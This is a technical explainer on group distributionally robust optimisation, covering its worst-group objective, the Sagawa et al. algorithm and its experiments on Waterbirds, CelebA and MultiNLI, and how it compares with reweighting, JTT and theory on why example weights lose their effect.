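# Group distributionally robust optimisation: worst-group gains from scratch and with pre-trained models

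## How group DRO works and what worst-group accuracy measures

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to do well on the group of examples it handles worst. Standard training aims for low average error, which a model can achieve while consistently failing on a small part of the data, such as photographs with an unusual background or sentences that break a common pattern. Group DRO takes training data that has been divided into groups and focuses on whichever group currently has the highest error. This usually lowers average accuracy somewhat.

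Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace the wider field of distributionally robust optimisation to work by Scarf in 1958. The data a model is used on may differ from its training data, so methods in this field define a set of conditions that might arise and minimise the error under the worst of them. Often the set is everything within a certain distance of the training data, but a wide set includes implausible conditions, and guarding against all of them makes a model too cautious. Hu and colleagues in 2018 and Oren and colleagues in 2019 instead used mixtures of known groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019, published at a conference in 2020), applied this approach to large neural networks and introduced the training algorithm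 that later studies use as their reference.

### Groups, core features and spurious features

Sagawa and colleagues also built Waterbirds, a dataset that shows the problem plainly. The task is to tell whether a picture shows a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds on forest, and put the remaining 5% of each on the other type of background. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists as follows.

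| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A group is a subset of the data fixed in advance, usually one combination of a class label (the correct answer) and an attribute (here the background). The bird is the core feature, because it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, because it is correlated with the label in the training data but otherwise unrelated to it. A model that used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of the 4,795 images, an average accuracy of 95.0%. But it would misclassify every waterbird on a land background and every landbird on a water background, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it does worst) would be zero.

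### Standard training, pre-trained models and the last layer

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through a series of layers, and a large set of adjustable numbers, the network's weights, governs what each layer does. A loss function scores every prediction. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it confidently picks a wrong one. Training changes the weights in small steps, each along the gradient of the loss, in the direction that lowers it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ training examples, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label:

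$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The average training loss can be written as a sum over groups, $\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, landbirds in forests make up 73% of the training data, while waterbirds on land make up 1.2%, or 56 images. A network can misclassify most of those 56 images and raise the average loss only slightly.

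A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns everything from the dataset at hand. It is more common to take a pre-trained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, and train it further on the task, which is called fine-tuning. Early research on group DRO mostly uses two pre-trained models: ResNet-50, an image network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words in books and English Wikipedia. The starting point could matter on Waterbirds because a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet has already processed many pictures of animals, while a network with random weights has to learn what a bird looks like from 4,795 images, and in nearly all of them the background predicts the label.

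Everything in the network before the last layer acts as a feature extractor, which converts the image into a list of numbers (the features). The last layer, which is linear, makes the prediction by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network may extract good features of the bird and still fail because its last layer gives the features of the background more weight.

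### The worst group as the objective

Group DRO leaves the network and the loss function alone and changes the quantity that training minimises. Suppose the data come from $m$ groups. The conditions a model might face are then all the mixtures of those groups, and a set of group weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$, none negative and all adding up to one, describes each mixture. The ordinary training set is one mixture. Another might consist mostly of waterbirds in forests. Group DRO minimises the loss under the worst mixture:

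$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

A search over infinitely many mixtures sounds laborious, but the answer is always a single group. For a given network the group losses are just $m$ numbers, and the loss of a mixture is a weighted average of them. No weighted average can exceed the largest number that goes into it, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight. With two groups whose losses are 0.1 and 1.5, an even mixture has a loss of 0.8, a mixture with 90% of the second group has 1.36, and the second group alone has 1.5. (If two groups tie for the highest loss, a blend of them is exactly as bad as either and never worse.) The objective therefore reduces to

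$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

This expression does not depend on group size, so 56 waterbirds on land count for more than 3,498 landbirds in forests whenever the waterbirds' average loss is higher. The method needs a group label on every training example, but the trained model takes only the image as input.

A small calculation shows how far ERM and group DRO can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 950 in a majority group and 50 in a minority group, each error counts as a loss of one, and only two classifiers are available.

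| | Majority (950) | Minority (50) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 40% |
| Classifier B | 94% | 88% | 93.7% | 88% |

ERM selects A, which is 2.35 points better on average. Group DRO selects B, which is 5 points worse on the majority but 48 points better on the minority. ERM would switch to B if the minority made up more than 5/53 of the data, or about 9.4%, while group DRO selects B at any proportion.

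### The algorithm, step by step

Finding the exact loss of every group after each small change to a network would take a full pass through the data each time. Sagawa and colleagues work with running estimates. Their algorithm stores a weight for every group alongside the network and repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
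2. Compute the network's loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all group weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the network's weights down the gradient of the example's loss, scaling the move by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Groups with high loss thus gain weight, and their examples change the network more. The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, so they update the weights gradually. In practice, training uses batches rather than single examples, and its running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

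The group weights are easiest to follow when all groups update together, as in the algorithm in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.1 and 1.5, and the step size is 0.1. The first weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.01} \approx 0.505$ and the second $0.5 \times e^{0.15} \approx 0.581$. Dividing both by their sum, 1.086, gives about 0.465 and 0.535. If the losses stay the same, ten such updates bring the weights to about 0.20 and 0.80. An example from the harder group then moves the network four times as far as one with an equal gradient from the easier group.

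The original algorithm updates one group per step, so the same shift takes about twenty steps. When the easy group is sampled, its weight also rises, from 0.5 to 0.5025 in this example, because a positive loss always multiplies the weight by a factor above one. The hard group gets ahead only because its factor is larger. The pace also depends on the step size. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) sets it to 0.1, while *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original default of 0.01, at which the weights move ten times more slowly.

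In a real run, the hard group's loss falls as the network improves on it, so its weight grows more slowly. The ratio between two groups' weights stops changing only when their losses are equal. A group that stays easier than the others throughout training loses nearly all its weight, so the network learns little from it directly.

### The convergence guarantee and its limits

Sagawa and colleagues proved that this procedure approaches the best attainable worst-group loss, under certain conditions. The loss must be non-negative, bounded and convex in $\theta$, its slope must be bounded as well, and $\theta$ must stay within a bounded convex region. Take the average of all the values of $\theta$ that the algorithm passes through in $T$ steps. Its worst-group loss then exceeds the optimum, in expectation, by at most

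$$m\sqrt{40\,C/T}, \qquad C = (RS)^2 + K^2 \ln m$$

where $R$, $S$ and $K$ are the bounds on the size of $\theta$, on the slope and on the loss. The excess shrinks with the square root of $T$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The factor $m$ is costlier than it looks. To bring the excess below a target $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples, roughly the square of the number of groups. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. For a task with four or six groups that is a welcome saving and hardly a decisive one.

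Convexity is the most important condition here. A convex loss has a bowl-shaped surface, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a separate dip. The loss of a last layer on fixed features is convex, but the loss of a whole ResNet-50 or BERT is not. Zhang and colleagues also assume convexity, so the case for using the algorithm on deep networks depends on experiments.

Group DRO minimises loss on the training data, and a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings its loss close to zero in all groups. Such a network is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO, however badly it does on new examples from the small groups. Better optimisation can't fix this, so Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO with strong regularisation, using measures such as early stopping that keep a network from fitting its training set completely.

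### What the measure captures, and the four benchmarks

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, measured on test data. A method's worst-group gain is its worst-group accuracy minus that of ERM in the same set-up, in percentage points. In the two-classifier example, the gain is 48 points.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several group accuracies, so it is sensitive to noise in groups with few test examples. To reduce this noise, Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets of Waterbirds. Because the training data is skewed, they weight the groups by their training proportions when they report average accuracy. They also acknowledge that real validation data would normally be as skewed as the training data, which makes tuning for the worst group harder than it is on Waterbirds. The worst group can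 also differ between models, so a worst-group gain may compare accuracies on two different groups. When Liu and colleagues trained with ERM, accuracy was 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 73.3% for landbirds on water, close enough that a small change in training could reverse the order.

Most of this research uses three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. CelebA consists of celebrity faces, and the task is to classify the hair as blond or not, with gender as the spurious feature. Idrissi and colleagues' counts show that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in the training set are blond. (Their table swaps the two bird types on Waterbirds, as does a list in Kirichenko and colleagues; the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.) Gender is a much weaker clue here than scenery is on Waterbirds. Labelling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, whereas labelling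 everyone "not blond" would be right 85% of the time. Blond men are hard to classify partly because blond hair is rare in the data.

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used negation words such as "never" or "nothing" for contradictions, so 76% of the pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of negation gives six groups.

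CivilComments holds comments from online news articles, and the task is to detect toxic ones. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. Testing uses eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and white), each with toxic and non-toxic comments, which makes 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and group DRO does not handle overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. On this dataset, then, the training objective uses those four groups, while worst-group accuracy is measured over the 16.

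| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest training group | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 0.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 4 in training, 16 in testing | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity (of the 4) | 4.7% |

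*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) takes good worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to imply that a model does not tend to treat mentions of identity as a sign of toxicity. That inference seems fair, but low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret. Only 11.3% of the training comments are toxic, and a model may miss toxic comments for that reason alone. Worst-group accuracy also does not reveal failures in groups that nobody defined.

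Worst-group accuracy is still in use. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) includes group DRO among its comparison methods and reports the minimum over the 16 groups of CivilComments. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (November 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 56.5% on Waterbirds and 44.0% on CivilComments, where the worst group is non-toxic comments that mention Black people.

### Rival methods

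Reweighting and subsampling are simpler methods with the same goal. Reweighting draws examples from small groups more often, so that every group supplies an equal number on average. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that, in networks already large enough to fit all the training data, increasing the size further raised worst-group error under reweighting but lowered it under subsampling.

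Reweighting fixes the group weights once, while group DRO adjusts them throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses some choice of fixed weights can always match group DRO, although finding those weights amounts to solving the group DRO problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, one solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighting of the two points leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

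Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, needs no group labels on the training data. It trains a first model briefly with ERM, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples (100 times on Waterbirds). The method assumes that the early mistakes fall mostly in the neglected groups. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, trains a network with ERM, then replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which all groups are equally large.

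All of these methods, including ERM, also depend on model selection, which means using validation data to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the step size or the strength of regularisation) and decide when to stop training. A researcher can pick the model with the highest worst-group accuracy if the validation data has group labels, but otherwise has to use average accuracy.

### The claim under examination

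Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, concluded that DRO methods produce large worst-group gains when models train from scratch, but that these gains "significantly shrink" with pre-trained models. They added that most earlier DRO results came from training from scratch, and advised caution in applying those results now that most practitioners fine-tune. Their description of earlier results does not fit the best-known studies. Sagawa and colleagues obtained their gains with pre-trained ResNet-50 and BERT models, and Liu and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues, and Kirichenko and colleagues used the same two models. Moreover, Kulkarni and colleagues used JTT to represent DRO when they compared the two starting points.

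Testing the claim for group DRO itself requires four training runs on the same task, with ERM and group DRO each trained once from random weights and once from the same pre-trained model. Comparing the two methods from each starting point gives two worst-group gains, and if the claim holds, the gain with pre-training is much smaller. The network design, groups, tuning effort and model selection rule must match across all four runs, or any of them could explain the difference between the gains. The four accuracies matter as well as the gains, because they help distinguish a gain that shrinks because ERM has improved from one that shrinks because group DRO has stopped working. For example, if ERM alone already reaches 85% on the worst group, no method can add more than 15 points.

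## The 2020 experiments: worst-group accuracy gained and average accuracy lost

Sagawa and colleagues obtained the best-known gains from group DRO with pre-trained models: a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a BERT on MultiNLI. In their final comparison, the gains in worst-group accuracy ranged from 11 to 41 points. These experiments cannot show whether pre-training made the gains smaller, because they included no matching runs from random weights. They do show that group DRO can produce a large gain even when the network is pre-trained, and that the size of the gain depends heavily on how closely the network fits its training data.

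### Networks that fit every training example

The first experiment used default settings and trained for many epochs (passes through the training data), with 300 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for ERM and used the same value for group DRO. The test accuracies were as follows.

| | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
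|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and 0.7 points on MultiNLI. All six networks had fitted their training data almost perfectly, with at least 99.0% accuracy even in the worst training group. When every group's loss is close to zero, the gradients that should change the network almost vanish and the group weights barely change. For example, a loss of 0.001 with a step size of 0.01 multiplies a group's weight by 1.00001.

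The remaining problem is a failure to generalise. The CelebA network correctly classified practically all of the 1,387 blond men in its training set, but only about two in five of those it had not seen. Group DRO relies on training losses, which no longer showed this problem.

Waterbirds is a partial exception. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy in every group, yet group DRO was 16.9 points better on the worst test group. The sampling error for a group of this size is about two points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, which is fair for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds. A plausible explanation is that the group losses differed early in training, when group DRO could still make the network rely more on features of the bird, and that some of this advantage lasted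 through the remaining epochs, but no experiment in the study isolates the cause.

### Strong penalties and early stopping

If a perfect fit to the training data leaves group DRO nothing to improve, preventing that fit should restore its effect. The study tried to prevent it with a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty and with early stopping. The penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large network weights and so limits how closely the network can fit individual examples. The usual strength for a ResNet-50 is $\lambda = 0.0001$; the study raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT.

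| | Worst group, ERM (training / test) | Worst group, group DRO (training / test) | Average test accuracy (ERM / group DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% / 21.3% | 97.5% / 84.6% | 95.7% / 96.6% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% / 37.8% | 93.4% / 86.7% | 95.8% / 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 7.1% / 6.7% | 74.2% / 86.0% | 93.8% / 93.2% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 14.2% / 25.0% | 85.1% / 88.3% | 94.6% / 91.8% |
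| MultiNLI, three epochs | 78.6% / 66.0% | 83.3% / 77.7% | 82.8% / 81.4% |

When a network can't fit all its training data, ERM and group DRO make errors on different examples. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM got 35.7% of its worst training group right, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Misclassifying the other 36 lowered its average training accuracy by only 0.75 points. Group DRO could not neglect those images, because their group would then have had the highest loss, which is what group DRO minimises. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's accuracy on its worst training group mostly carried over to new images.

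On Waterbirds, the table shows group DRO beating ERM in worst-group accuracy by 63.3 points with the strong penalty and by 79.3 with early stopping. Well over half of each gain comes from a drop in ERM's own worst-group accuracy, which was 60.0% when the network was fully trained but 21.3% with the strong penalty and 6.7% with early stopping. Measured against the fully trained ERM network, group DRO's gains are 24.6 and 26.0 points, which are still large. Comparing two methods in the same set-up can mislead when the set-up suits only one of them.

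On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, however, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM and also higher average accuracy, by 0.9 points. ERM minimises average loss, which is not the same as the number of errors, so a penalised ERM network need not have the best average accuracy.

One epoch on Waterbirds is about 38 updates with batches of 128 images. A network with random weights could hardly learn to recognise birds in that time. The 86.0% that group DRO reached must therefore depend heavily on features the ResNet-50 already had, which is consistent with later work that retrains only the last layer.

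By contrast, none of the seven penalty strengths tried, from 0.01 to 10, improved BERT's worst-group accuracy, but stopping after three epochs raised it to 77.7% under group DRO. Three epochs is a standard length for fine-tuning BERT, and the 20-epoch run was longer than normal, so the 11.7-point gain on MultiNLI needed no unusual regularisation.

Other kinds of regularisation seem to work about as well as an $\ell_2$ penalty. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) found that, across five datasets, group DRO and two balancing methods had similar or slightly better worst-group accuracy when random noise was added to the gradients instead.

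### The adjustment for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalised worse than large ones. In the penalised group DRO network on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore still mean unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding an allowance to each group's training loss, which is larger when the group has few examples:

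$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root is used because bounds on generalisation error commonly shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. The formula is a heuristic and does not measure how badly a particular group generalises.

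With $C = 2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Even if the waterbirds' training loss were zero, they would count as the worse of the two groups until the landbirds' loss exceeded 0.23. The adjustment makes the network keep fitting the small group after ordinary group DRO would have shifted weight to another. With $C = 4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. Adding the same terms to ERM would have no effect, because they sum to a constant.

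| | Worst group, unadjusted | Worst group, adjusted | Average, unadjusted | Average, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

On Waterbirds, most of group DRO's loss in average accuracy came from this adjustment. Compared with fully trained ERM, penalised group DRO without the adjustment gained 24.6 points in worst-group accuracy and lost 0.7 points in average accuracy. Adding the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points and lowered average accuracy by another 2.9. Someone who cares about both might well leave the adjustment out. On CelebA it made little difference. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 examples, so for the same $C$ the allowance is only a fifth as large as on Waterbirds, and the penalty had already made the groups' generalisation gaps more alike.

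### The tuned comparison

In the study's final comparison, each method used its own best settings. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths for the image networks and stopping times for all networks, and kept the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They also trained a reweighted model by sampling equally from every group. Only group DRO could use the size adjustment, and they tried it at just one penalty strength per image dataset to limit the number of extra attempts.

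| | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: reweighting | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: reweighting | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points on Waterbirds and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 41.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.0, and on MultiNLI the gain was 11.3 points and the loss 1.4.

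Whether this is a good trade-off depends on the data the model will be used on. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2% in the average, so a gain of 27.7 points for them raises it by 0.3 points. Combined accuracy on the other three groups must have fallen by nearly 4 points. If waterbirds on land made up about 12% of the data and the other groups kept their relative sizes, the two models would have equal average accuracy. Above that share, group DRO would have the higher average. The same calculation for blond men in CelebA gives a share of about 5%, compared with 0.9% in the training set.

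*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) followed the original set-up with pre-trained models and found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 23.8 points on Waterbirds, 40.9 on CelebA and 7.6 on MultiNLI, where it used the smaller language model DistilBERT. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 85.2% to 90.1%, whereas the original study reported a 3.5-point loss. The two averages are weighted differently, which matters a great deal here. The 2021 paper averaged over the test images as they stand, with balanced backgrounds, while the original study's figure is for data as skewed as the training set.

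Most of group DRO's gain on the two image tasks seems to come from balancing the groups, and little of it from adapting the weights during training. Reweighting, which only samples the groups equally, accounted for 24.3 of the 27.7 points gained on Waterbirds and 35.5 of the 41.1 on CelebA. Given the standard deviations in the study, group DRO's remaining lead is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. Part of that lead may come from the size adjustment. Without it, the two regularised group DRO runs on Waterbirds reached 84.6% and 86.0%, both below reweighting's 88.0%, although those runs had less tuning.

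On MultiNLI, group DRO clearly outperformed reweighting, which samples the groups equally. Its worst-group accuracy was 11.3 points above ERM's, while reweighting's was 1.6 points below. Sagawa and colleagues attribute reweighting's failure to too much emphasis on the rare group, which the network then fitted at the expense of the others. Group DRO, by contrast, reduces a group's influence as soon as its loss falls below that of the others.

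This comparison also used the best stopping point for ERM, but later studies tuned ERM more thoroughly and got stronger baselines from the same pre-trained models.

Group DRO does not need perfect group labels. In another CelebA experiment with the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for ERM.

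### When fixed weights are enough

Equal weights failed on MultiNLI, but other fixed weights might have worked. Such weights exist for convex losses under mild conditions, because group DRO is then like a game with an equilibrium, in which one side picks the network and the other picks the mixture of groups. At the equilibrium, the second side picks a worst mixture $Q^*$, and no other network does better on $Q^*$ than the group DRO solution $\theta^*$. So $\theta^*$ minimises an ordinary weighted loss, with the proportions of $Q^*$ as its weights.

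The two-point counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues shows what can go wrong without convexity. Suppose the losses are as follows.

| | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided solution A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced solution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lopsided solution B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Give point 1 a weight of $w$ and point 2 a weight of $1-w$. The balanced solution has a weighted loss of 0.6 for every $w$, while solution A has a weighted loss of $1-w$ and solution B has $w$. The smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ is never above 0.5, so either A or B always has a lower weighted loss than the balanced solution. This couldn't happen with a convex loss, because the loss halfway between A and B would be at most 0.5 on each point. With equal weights, that halfway solution would have a weighted loss no higher than that of A or B.

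The loss of a deep network is not convex, so group DRO may reach solutions that are not optimal under any fixed weighting. The counterexample proves that this is possible, but not that it happened on MultiNLI, where a search over other fixed weights might have narrowed the gap.

### Why weights can lose their effect

The similar results of group DRO and ERM in the first experiment fit a wider pattern. Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) that weights on training examples had less and less effect on an unregularised network as training went on. An $\ell_2$ penalty restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of this in *Understanding the role of importance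 weighting for deep learning* (2021).

The shape of the usual classification loss explains much of it. When a network classifies an example correctly with a large margin $m$ (roughly, its confidence in the right answer), the loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this loss by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin. Balancing the largest and smallest groups of Waterbirds takes a relative weight of about 62, and the logarithm of 62 is 4.1. That matters while margins are around 5. But a network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by raising all its margins, and once they reach 500, a shift of 4 is negligible. For linear models, both weighted and unweighted training approach the max-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest training example as far from the decision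 boundary as possible.

This shared end point can be bad for small groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* explains why in terms of memorisation. A model that relies on the background has to memorise only the few training images in which the background misleads, whereas one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to make out, and these occur in all groups. Memorising takes large coefficients, and the max-margin solution is the one with the smallest coefficients that still fits the data, so it tends to rely on the spurious feature. In a simplified linear setting, the study proved that a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, whereas a small reweighted model can stay below one quarter. The proof needs a majority of at least 99.95%, far more extreme than in Waterbirds. Still, on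 CelebA the worst-group test error of reweighted networks rose from 25.6% for the narrowest to over 60% for those wide enough to fit all the training data.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. A linear model with squared loss illustrates the core of their argument. Suppose the model is trained on two examples, $x_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ with target 1 and $x_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ with target −1. Every gradient step adds multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the parameters $\theta$. The weights change only these multiples, so they can't move $\theta$ in any other direction. If training starts at $(0, 0, 0)$, the only reachable point that fits both targets is $x_1 - x_2 = (1, -1, 0)$, so ERM, reweighting and group DRO must all end there if they fit the data.

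If training starts at $(0, 0, 3)$ instead, all three methods again have only one reachable solution, $(0, -2, 1)$. It fits the training examples just as well as the first solution, but for a new input $(1, 0, 0)$ it predicts 0 instead of 1. The end point therefore depends on where training starts, not on the weights. For this reason, Zhai and colleagues list pre-training on large datasets among the promising ways to improve worst-group performance.

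This theory gives no reason to expect group DRO's gains to shrink with pre-training, because it predicts no gain at convergence whether training starts from scratch or from a pre-trained model. Any difference between the two would have to come from training that stops short of a perfect fit, or from networks that violate the theory's assumptions.

Those assumptions are strong. For squared loss, the result covers linear models with more parameters than examples, and fully connected networks wide enough to behave almost linearly around their starting point. Training must continue indefinitely in small steps, and the weights must settle at values above zero. For the logistic loss used in classification, the result for unregularised training holds only for linear models. A ResNet-50 is neither linear nor wide enough to behave almost linearly, and practical training is finite.

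Zhai and colleagues also proved that a weak $\ell_2$ penalty doesn't help. For a very wide network with squared loss, if the regularised training error still falls below $\varepsilon$, the network's predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to keep the training error well above zero, which agrees with the jump in group DRO's accuracy when Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ a thousandfold or more. Still, the penalised group DRO network on Waterbirds had an average training accuracy of 99.1%, so a penalty can raise the training loss while leaving almost all training examples correctly classified.

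More recent theory helps explain the Waterbirds exception. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) covers certain very large networks whose output quadruples when all their weights double. In these networks too, positive weights on the training examples leave the limiting max-margin problem unchanged. But that problem can have several solutions, and the example weights may influence which one training reaches. Two networks could then fit the same data perfectly and still classify a waterbird in a forest differently.

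The early phase of training also matters. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples for each of two classes and 10 for each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to do the same for the two small ones. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting changes the order in which the model learns but not the final solution. This explains why early stopping can preserve an advantage that longer training removes, although the study concerns rare classes and not spurious features.

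A different loss function, such as one that requires larger margins for smaller groups, can also make the weights affect the final model, which brings back the trade-off between groups. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024), the setting that lowered worst-group error raised the majority group's error.

### Noisy groups and hard groups

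A group can also have a high loss because it is impossible to predict well, even if the network hasn't neglected it. Suppose 20% of the labels in one group are wrong, at random, in a two-class task. Unless the network memorises the wrong labels, its average loss in that group can't fall below about 0.50. If a clean group has a loss of 0.1, the gap of 0.4 will persist. With a step size of 0.01 and all groups updating together, the two groups start with equal weights, but after 1,000 updates the noisy group's weight is 55 times the clean group's and still growing.

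Piratla and colleagues built this case with a linear classifier and three groups: 450 examples with 20% of labels flipped, 450 clean examples, and a clean minority of 100. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, which trains on whichever group's gradient most reduces the loss of all groups together. In a parallel test on handwritten digits with a ResNet-18, group DRO had both lower worst-group accuracy (85.9% against 88.8%) and lower average accuracy (86.0% against 88.9%) than their method.

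A network that memorises its training set reduces the loss to zero on every group, including the noisy one, so group DRO does not give the noisy group extra weight. The regularisation that made group DRO effective in the earlier findings prevents this memorisation, and so leaves the method exposed to noise.

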